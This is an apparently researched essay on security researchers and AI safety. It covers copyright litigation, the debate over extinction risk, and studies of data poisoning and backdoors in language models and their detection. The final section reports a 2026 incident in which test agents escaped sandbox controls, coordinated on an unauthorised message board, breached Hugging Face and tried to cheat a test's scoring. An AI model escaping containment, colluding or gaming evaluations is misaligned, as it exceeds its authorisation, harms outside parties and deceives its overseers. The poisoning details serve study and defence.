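The case is less helpful for proving what a model trained on. The class covered books that Anthropic had downloaded, whether or not it had trained on them, and the proof came from the company's own downloads. Anthropic resisted showing the court which copies it had used, and in April 2025 it took back a spreadsheet that listed the contents of various training sets. The writers could not have proved training by asking Claude to recite their books, because filters screened what the model showed the public. An artist whose pictures a crawler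 took from a public website has no pirate library to use as evidence, and may never have registered the pictures for copyright.

In a settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, and to destroy the pirated files. *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025), by two of the writers' lawyers, supported the request for preliminary approval, which Alsup granted that September.

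### Was the settlement just a cost of growth?

Zhao claims that AI companies grow first and treat any legal penalty as a cost of doing business. Judged by the price of books, Anthropic made a bad bargain. If used copies cost $15 each (an invented figure), buying five million titles would have cost $75 million before scanning, a twentieth of Anthropic's settlement.

Alsup's June 2025 order put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion, so by that figure the $1.5 billion settlement was more than a year's revenue. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the settlement equals a little over eight days of revenue. The company had grown so quickly that it could easily afford a penalty that might have ruined it in 2022, much as Zhao describes.

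This doesn't show that Anthropic planned it that way. Amodei's remark about a "slog" suggests that he wanted to avoid trouble and delay, which is different from estimating a future fine and deciding to pay it. A trial could also have cost Anthropic much more, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, or more than $70 billion for the books in the settlement. The legal risk also led Anthropic to start buying books. The case fits Zhao's claim about one company, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the industry thinks the same way.

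### What Zhao says now

In 2026 Zhao has talked more about ethics than about the industry's finances. In *Protecting Artists from AI*, he spoke to Dang, a student interviewer, about consent and lost livelihoods, and he also blamed his own profession: "This generation of computer scientists failed because we didn't study ethics." The abstract of his September 2026 IEEE talk, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, claims that economic motives are shaping how people see AI's limitations and harms. Neither text mentions a data shortage or a bubble, though this doesn't mean he has changed his mind about them.

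The claim about economic motives is plausible but very broad. *Bartz* provides one example, since Anthropic argued that it had needed the pirated copies for training while resisting requests to show which ones it had used. But industry money doesn't always prevent criticism. Zhao criticises companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, although the biography published with the abstract lists faculty awards from all three.

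Soon after Glaze came out, someone anonymously added it to a list of viruses, and computers began to flag it as malware. Zhao blamed "tech bros" on little evidence. Chicago magazine reported that nobody really knows who did it.

Zhao continues because artists are losing work now. He thinks protecting them is worthwhile whatever happens to the AI companies, even if his forecasts are wrong. He told Dang he had seen people with 20 or 30 years in art "now driving Ubers to feed their families", and complained that too many people in big tech think only about money or the future of AI.

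Some evidence beyond his own examples suggests that artists have lost work. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that after image generators appeared, advertised jobs in image creation on a large online freelance marketplace fell by about 17 percent relative to jobs that AI was less likely to affect. The study can't show how many artists left the profession.

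## Do these researchers reject the AI safety community or work apart from it?

When Zhao complains that people in big tech think only about money or the future of AI, he may sound as if he is dismissing the AI safety community. But he was talking about artists who had lost their livelihoods, and he didn't mention extinction. It is easy to read too much into such remarks, because a researcher who works on other problems could take any of four attitudes to catastrophic risk:

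- She may reject the community outright, because she thinks its main claim is false or its work does harm.
- She may doubt the capabilities that the risk argument assumes, because she expects AI to stay too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- She may put present harms first, whether or not the larger risk is real.
- She may be absent from the debate, having said nothing about it in public.

These attitudes can overlap, but different evidence would change them. Someone who expected AI to stay weak should worry more as models improve. Better models need not change the mind of someone who puts present harms first, since the artists are still out of work. Researchers who say nothing about alignment give no reason that could be disputed.

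None of the six professors who lead these groups appears to have rejected the community outright.

| Professor | Closest attitude | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Zhao | Doubt about capabilities, and priority for present harms | Interviews, August 2024 and January 2025 |
| Heather Zheng | Priority for present harms | Interview, August 2024 |
| Franziska Roesner | Priority for present and foreseeable harms | Panel talk, May 2024 |
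| Tadayoshi Kohno | Absent from the extinction debate | No statement found |
| Atul Prakash | Absent | No statement found |
| Z. Morley Mao | Absent | No statement found |

### What Zhao and Zheng have said

Zhao and Zheng were interviewed on an episode of the University of Chicago's podcast Big Brains, released on 8 August 2024. Zhao called the hype around intelligence "really overblown" and said that language models were plateauing, partly because of a data shortage, which he raised again in January 2025.

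Most arguments for catastrophic risk assume that AI will become far more capable than it is now. Those arguments would have failed if models had been about to peak in 2024. Zhao was explaining why people should expect less of chatbots, which he thought would always make things up, and he didn't draw this conclusion about risk himself. Models have improved greatly since, so anyone who dismissed the risk on these grounds would now need another reason.

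In Freakonomics Radio's *How to Poison the A.I. Machine*, from 24 January 2025, Zhao recalled that journalists used to ask him when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as a person) was coming. The remark suggests that he thought the excitement had faded, which fits his doubts about capability, but he could have found the question tiresome without believing that AGI would never arrive. In the same interview he compared himself to an umbrella against short-term harm, which describes the job he has chosen but leaves open whether longer-term harm is real. HeAlso gave Lovelace "basic human empathy" as his reason for helping artists, which is a similarly immediate concern.

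Zhao uses the safety community's best-known phrase, "existential risk", for the danger artists face every day that a model might absorb their work and end their careers. He said this on the Big Brains podcast. The University of Chicago's *Prof. Ben Zhao Talks AI Dangers on UChicago Big Brains Podcast* advertised an earlier episode with him, where the dangers were misuse by "bad actors", including fake restaurant reviews and backdoors.

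In 2024 he wondered whether people who believe that "technology is more important than humankind" had watched too many *Matrix* films, in which machines enslave humanity. The remark could be mistaken for a jab at AI safety, but many in the AI safety community would agree with him about such people. He does not oppose capable AI as such. When the host asked what he hoped to be discussing in two or three years, he named robots that take over dangerous and backbreaking jobs. He also said that many employees of large tech companies supported his work, and that his talks at AI companies had been well received.

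Zheng has said less than Zhao. Like Zhao, she presents Nightshade as a way to make companies pay for data, and she doesn't object to training itself. "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine," she said. She was talking about copyright, so it would be unfair to treat this as her view of alignment. An alignment researcher wouldn't accept it as a general rule, since a model trained entirely on licensed books could still deceive its users. She expected the artists' problem to spread to writing, voices and choreography, which is a broad worry about the present. She has made no known statement about extinction.

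### Less to go on at Washington and Michigan

Roesner's list of worries from May 2024 puts present harms first, though it includes one about something 20 years away. Kohno looks up to 15 years ahead and spent two years on an AI safety committee, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the whole subject. Neither seems to have commented publicly on the risk of human extinction from AI. They may doubt the risk, think others are better placed to study it, or just work on what they know.

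The same goes for Prakash and Mao, who have said even less about AI's wider effects. Kentaro Toyama, a professor in Michigan's School of Information, has said more. In a radio interview on 17 September, WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), he said that an AI doomsday was "definitely possible". He ranked disasters by the number of zeros in the number of people affected. He guessed that AI could already cause a level four or five disaster, harming tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and that level nine, affecting billions, could be years or even months away.

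Toyama was more sceptical that AI would kill everyone. He studies technology and global development and isn't one of the security group's leaders, so his view shows only that people on campus disagree.

### Signatures, funding and campus groups

Signatures on three public statements about AI risk may offer a simpler test of where these researchers stand. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such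 as pandemics and nuclear war". In October 2025 the institute published a third statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it.

Dawn Song of Berkeley, a co-author of the stop-sign study, signed the extinction statement. Whether any of the six professors signed any of the three is unconfirmed, but the answer would be weaker evidence of their views than it seems. Someone can fear extinction and still think a six-month pause is pointless. Some people never sign open letters, and others may not hear about one in time.

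Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of security professors take extinction risk seriously, that 5 percent of those sign a particular letter, and that nobody else does. The probability that a professor who hasn't signed takes the risk seriously is then

$$\frac{0.30\times 0.95}{0.30\times 0.95+0.70}\approx 0.29$$

The missing signature lowers the estimate from 30 percent to 29 percent. If 90 percent of the worried professors signed, the estimate would fall to about 4 percent, so a missing name is informative only when nearly everyone who agrees with a letter signs it. A signature can also mislead, as when Elon Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

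Some statements are signed mainly by people outside universities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 request that the US government support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories came from the major Western AI companies and included chief scientists and co-founders, so a professor's absence from the list probably reflects where she works.

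Funding is a better guide to which research communities each group belongs to. The stop-sign paper credits the National Science Foundation and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, among others. DARPA helped fund Glaze, and the US Department of Transportation supports the centre that houses Mao's vehicle projects. Companies have also given Zhao faculty awards. None of the six is known to have received a grant from a funder mainly concerned with catastrophic risk.

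This suggests that institutions separate these researchers from the AI safety community more than opinions do. A group with steady public funding has little reason to apply to a safety funder. A funder's purpose is also a poor guide to what the recipient wants to achieve. For example, DARPA was paying for defences against deception, but the Chicago lab used some of the money to help artists deceive AI models.

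Chicago also has an Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), led by the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, which studies nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. At Michigan, students run an AI Safety Initiative. There's no sign that the leaders of the security groups have taken part in either. This fits the other evidence that they work apart from the safety community, but it doesn't show a deliberate refusal, because professors ignore most of what happens in other departments.

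### Emily Bender's rejection

An explicit rejection comes from Emily Bender, who works elsewhere at the University of Washington and runs its computational linguistics programme, according to KQED. She told the BBC that AI companies' warnings of dangers to humanity are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". She said the companies want people to worry about a future system "that destroys humanity" and forget about environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The university's Tech Policy Lab publicised her comments on 14 May in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

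She is blunter on the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) is about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on "The Existential Threat of AI". In their summary of the episode, dated 4 May, they go well beyond having other priorities, calling the speakers "x-riskers" and Sanders's interest a "descent into doomerism".

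Bender also objects to how the press chooses its experts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The essay criticises journalists for readily believing industry insiders, whether they promise wonders or disaster, while ignoring the industry's critics or labelling them sceptics.

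She has a point, since building a model doesn't make someone an authority on what it will do to society. But people with no AI to sell share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against superintelligence, cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10 percent. An earlier survey found 5 percent. These numbers may be little better than guesses, but they are hard to explain as marketing.

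Bender doesn't speak for the security lab. She is a faculty associate of the Tech Policy Lab, a separate centre that Kohno has co-directed. A centre can publicise an associate's comments without endorsing them, and there's no evidence that Roesner or Kohno shares her view of the AI safety community.

### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

Bender's criticism rests partly on an argument that predates ChatGPT. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace that argument to concerns that misguided fears about AI would send resources to the wrong problems, and cite a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Calo, a Washington law professor, later wrote with Kohno about tricking robots, so one of the security lab's collaborators had raised this concern. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop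 talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

The argument is that attention and money are limited, so politicians and journalists who spend their time on future machines have less for harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions or the deepfake pornography that the Washington lab studies. A further claim is that AI companies benefit, because warnings of extinction make their products look powerful and draw scrutiny away from their present conduct.

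Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares this with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. The comparison is strained in one respect, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while an AI company that warns of extinction gives governments a reason to regulate it.

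Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the more modest claim that such warnings can also advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. This is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. An executive can be frightened of his product and still notice that the fear impresses investors.

Some sceptics think regulation is part of the appeal of doomsday talk. TVW reports their concern that such talk could lead to rules that favour tech giants over smaller competitors. A large company can pay for safety tests and lawyers that a start-up can't afford. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

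However, not all the companies have acted as if they want such rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harms, and Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have played down the danger of extinction. Someone who accepts the distraction argument could reply that companies like discussing distant risks because discussion burdens them less than a law would. That would explain why OpenAI opposed the bill, but not why Zuckerberg and Huang play down the danger.

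*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. But ChatGPT may have attracted the interest and investment, and the faster development that followed may have made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, proponents would still need to show that the money distracts from present harms. The paper finds it more plausible that tech executives could distract lawmakers by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. But it also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

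Whether the warnings distract people is also a separate question from whether they are true, because a warning about a real danger can still take attention from other things that matter, and a false one may not.

### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

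In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact. In the last experiment, they rated all three.

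If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should give immediate harms lower ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
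| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Smaller *P* values mean stronger evidence that the headlines had an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would be likely to pass by chance.

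The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study looks like distraction. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and there was no such drop in the larger third study. People in that third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability.

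The experiments are limited even as a test of individuals. The control group read nothing, so part of any effect could come simply from reading about AI. Participants also saw only five headlines, and several years of alarming news might affect them differently.

A more serious limit is that a rating scale doesn't make anyone choose between risks. A participant can give extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten each, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to decide what goes in it, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which are closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Members of the public also don't allocate research grants or committee hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals,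 but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Testing that claim would require estimating what funders and lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT complicates the comparison because it drew attention to every kind of AI risk. Spending on present harms could have risen after 2022 and still be lower than it would have been without the extinction debate.

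## Where do their methods and people meet alignment research?

Adversarial machine learning and alignment research share techniques, and a few people have worked on both, although those who make the distraction argument treat the two fields as rivals for money and attention. The clearest example of a shared technique is data poisoning, which the Chicago lab gives to artists as a defence and alignment researchers at Anthropic study as a danger to language models.

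### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, however much text it trains on. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

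They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each size on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

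Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs, a measure that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

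The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. The smallest model was trained on the same number of poisoned documents but less than a twentieth as much text, and the attack worked about equally well.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in a more worrying backdoor attack. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

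These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot, because companies train their models further before release, and similar training removed the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during the main training. Anthropic describes the gibberish attack as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### What Nightshade and the Anthropic study share

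Nightshade relies on the same weakness. In both cases the poisoner only has to put material online where a company will collect it, and needs no access to the training itself. Both teams also found that a tiny fraction of the training data could be enough. But the amounts they measured follow different rules:

$$n_{\text{Nightshade}}\approx 0.02\,c \qquad\qquad n_{\text{backdoor}}\approx \text{constant}$$

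Here n is the number of poisoned items needed and c is the number of clean pictures related to the concept under attack. If the clean pictures of dogs double, Shan and colleagues need twice as much poison. This is probably because Nightshade has to change what a model does with an ordinary word. Every clean picture of a dog reinforces the right answer, whereas almost no clean text contains the secret trigger phrase, so there is almost nothing to counteract that poison. Artists therefore can't use the figure of 250 to estimate how many altered pictures they would need.

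| | Nightshade | The 250-document study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Image generators | Language models |
| When the damage appears | In response to ordinary prompts | Only after a trigger |
| Poisoner | An artist whose work a company took | A malicious outsider |
| Who needs protection | The artist | The company and its users |

In computer security terms, both are data poisoning, but only the second is a backdoor. The last two rows concern values, so no experiment could settle them.

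Anthropic defended publishing the result by arguing that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Critics of Fawkes and Glaze made the same point about artists, who also have to act first, and this is the main weakness of the Chicago lab's tools.

Souly and colleagues don't cite Nightshade, although two of them, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, had helped break Glaze. They may have left Nightshade out because it concerns images.

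### How Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor

The Chicago lab has also worked against poisoning. In 2019, four years before Nightshade, Zhao, Zheng and Shan published a method for finding backdoors in image classifiers with Wang, Yao and others. Their paper, *Neural Cleanse*, describes a user who downloads a trained model, or pays someone else to train one, and can't check what went into it. A rogue employee, for example, might have trained the model to identify anyone with a small white square on their picture as Bill Gates.

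The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model mistake every face for Gates should require large changes to the pictures. In an infected model, a patch of a few pixels is enough. The researchers therefore take each label in turn and search for the smallest patch that sends every picture to that label:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,|m|\quad\text{for } x\in X$$

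X is a set of clean pictures, x is one of them, f is the model and y_t is the suspected label. Δ holds the colours of the patch. The mask m sets how much the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The first term penalises a patch that fails to produce the label, the second penalises a large patch, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers adjusted λ until the patch worked on more than 99 percent of the pictures.

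They then looked for a label whose patch was unusually small. Suppose, with invented numbers, a model has five labels whose smallest patches measure 110, 105, 100, 90 and 15 pixels. The median is 100, and the patches differ from it by 10, 5, 0, 10 and 85. The median of those differences is 10, which the researchers would multiply by a standard factor of 1.4826 to get about 14.8. Dividing the last label's difference of 85 by that number gives its anomaly index, 5.7. The researchers flagged any label with an unusually small patch and an index above 2.

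They tested six infected models, which recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. Each had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method was less precise about which label was infected. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, the method found the infected label but also flagged 23 others. The researchers saw this as a useful warning, since those labels were easier to attack than most.

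The search doesn't always recover the attacker's own trigger. In four models, the recovered patch was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the other two, it was much smaller and elsewhere in the picture, but it worked just as well, so it may still be enough for someone who wants to repair the model.

*Neural Cleanse* starts from a problem familiar to alignment researchers. Nobody can test a neural network on every possible input, or yet read its behaviour directly from its internal numbers. Wang and colleagues assume somebody planted the hidden behaviour, while alignment researchers also worry that ordinary training could produce such behaviour by accident.

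The method is hard to apply to a chatbot. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and most of them are clean, so there is a normal patch size to compare with. A language model has no such list because it can write anything. Words also can't change gradually, as a pixel's colour can, so it is harder to search for a trigger.

### Finding backdoors in language models

Alignment researchers have used backdoors as a stand-in for deception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues planted backdoors in language models to see whether safety training would remove them. The backdoors survived, and training the models on inputs designed to expose bad behaviour could even make them better at hiding the trigger.

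*Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, looks for poisoned examples that a model has memorised and might repeat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases but not all. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results aren't enough to certify a large commercial model as clean.

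A model that hasn't memorised its poison may escape the scanner. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried another approach, which doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. As each prompt passes through a model, it produces internal numbers called activations, and the researchers train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then run other prompts through both models and score the difference:

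$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert_2$$

Here h_l is the model's activations at layer l when it reads prompt x. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score higher than normal, which gives the auditor a clue. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. High scores on milder prompts about the books could point an auditor towards the subject.

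The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by a version of this score that ignores the size of the activations, and graded the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect order. The ranking for the Harry Potter model got 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model that imitated one of Hubinger's sleeper agents got only 0.40, against 0.17. The method also needs some test prompts somewhere near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write most of the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups related to the trigger by hand. They expect any large collection of prompts to include such groups, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger.

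Detecting a backdoor trigger does not necessarily make it possible to control the behaviour it causes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. They found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing those features did not always change the output language. Removing other features did suppress the switch. The researchers already knew the triggers, so their study is more useful for understanding a backdoor than for finding one.

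Haselhorst and colleagues cite Neural Cleanse among the methods that reconstruct a trigger, and object that these methods must assume the trigger's form. They describe their own task as "alignment auditing", which means looking for hidden behaviour that the auditor has not been told to expect. The Chicago lab treated hidden behaviour as a problem of untrustworthy suppliers, but it has since become part of alignment research.

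### Where the stop-sign authors went

The nine authors of the stop-sign study have taken different paths since 2018.

| Author | Later work | Links to AI companies or safety organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atul Prakash | Stayed at Michigan | Visiting scientist at Google, 2017–18 |
| Tadayoshi Kohno | Washington, then Georgetown from 2025 | AI safety committee at the Partnership on AI, 2022–23 |
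| Kevin Eykholt | Security research at IBM | IBM also builds AI models |
| Amir Rahmati | Stony Brook University | None known |
| Earlence Fernandes | University of California San Diego | None known |
| Chaowei Xiao | Nvidia, then university posts | Employed by Nvidia |
| Ivan Evtimov | Meta | Co-wrote an attack used in the 250-document study |
| Bo Li | University of Illinois | Co-founded Virtue AI; worked with the Center for AI Safety |
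| Dawn Song | Stayed at Berkeley | Co-founded Virtue AI; signed the extinction statement |

Most of them stayed with security but moved from cameras to language models. Fernandes, for example, has studied how hidden instructions can make an AI agent misuse its tools, a danger close to the one Roesner and Kohno found in ChatGPT's plugins. Xiao has worked on automatically writing prompts that get past a chatbot's refusals.

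Evtimov has the most direct link to the 250-document study. At Meta he co-wrote *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) with Rando, Carlini and others, which introduced the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues reproduced. The 250-document study also cites a 2017 paper by Song, Li and three colleagues when it defines a backdoor attack. Evtimov, Song and Li, three of the stop-sign paper's nine authors, therefore co-wrote work that Anthropic's alignment team later built on.

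The closest ties to the AI safety community come through Berkeley, not Michigan or Washington. Song was an adviser to Dan Hendrycks during his doctorate there, and he went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. She also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warns that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems. Li worked with Hendrycks's centre on *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks that make language models do harmful things.

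Song and Li also helped found Virtue AI, a company that sells security for AI systems. They seem to have taken up safety work while continuing their security work. Their example shows that researchers with a background in adversarial attacks can work with the safety community, but it is little evidence of what their former co-authors think.

### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini is a security researcher who never belonged to any of the three groups. On 5 March 2025 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to work on safety and security at Anthropic.

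In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini complained that DeepMind's leadership had made it harder to publish research on security and privacy. He thinks researchers should by default share what they learn about flaws in machine learning, because no single organisation can solve the problem. He had considered a university post and a new security nonprofit, in which several funders had shown interest. He chose Anthropic mainly to influence the design of large models before their release.

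At that time he did not expect "full artificial general intelligence" within two or three years, but he gave his forecast "large error bars" and said he would reconsider his plans if it began to look possible. He thought language models would transform society, perhaps as much as the internet or the industrial revolution had. He also thought that avoiding a future that put everyone's safety at risk would take a lot of progress, and soon. He did not mention extinction. He expressed more worry about future systems than the three groups' leaders have in public, but his worry did not depend on expecting those systems soon.

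Zhao might agree with the line "Never trust a company completely" in Carlini's announcement, but the two drew opposite conclusions from that distrust. Zhao builds tools against AI companies from outside, whereas Carlini joined one after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff and promised himself he would review the decision after a year.

Carlini was still with Anthropic in 2026, when Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, named him among the staff reported to be meeting the US Commerce Department. The profile *Nicholas Carlini* from MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, lists "scheming and deception" among his subjects, alongside testing models by attacking them. Scheming, in which a model pursues an aim of its own and hides it, is an alignment problem in the strict sense, and Carlini approaches it as someone whose job is to attack systems.

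### The Hugging Face incident

Security researchers usually have a person in mind when they define an attacker, but in July 2026 the attackers were AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

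OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, although they were supposed to be working separately. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

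Hugging Face could treat this as an ordinary intrusion, since it had to get the intruder out of its systems whatever the motive. The motive was unusual, though, because the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do.

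On a security reading, OpenAI ran dangerous software in a weak container and didn't watch it closely enough. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The best evidence for this reading is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had some of the protection it needed.

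An alignment researcher would ask why the agents attacked a real company to improve their scores when OpenAI had asked them to hack test targets. No outsider had planted an instruction for them to follow. The plugin study from Washington would have missed this attacker, because it did not treat the language model as an adversary with its own aims.

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company plans to strengthen isolation and respond to incidents faster, but also to change how it trains models and audit their alignment more. The isolation has to hold against models that keep getting better at finding weaknesses, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

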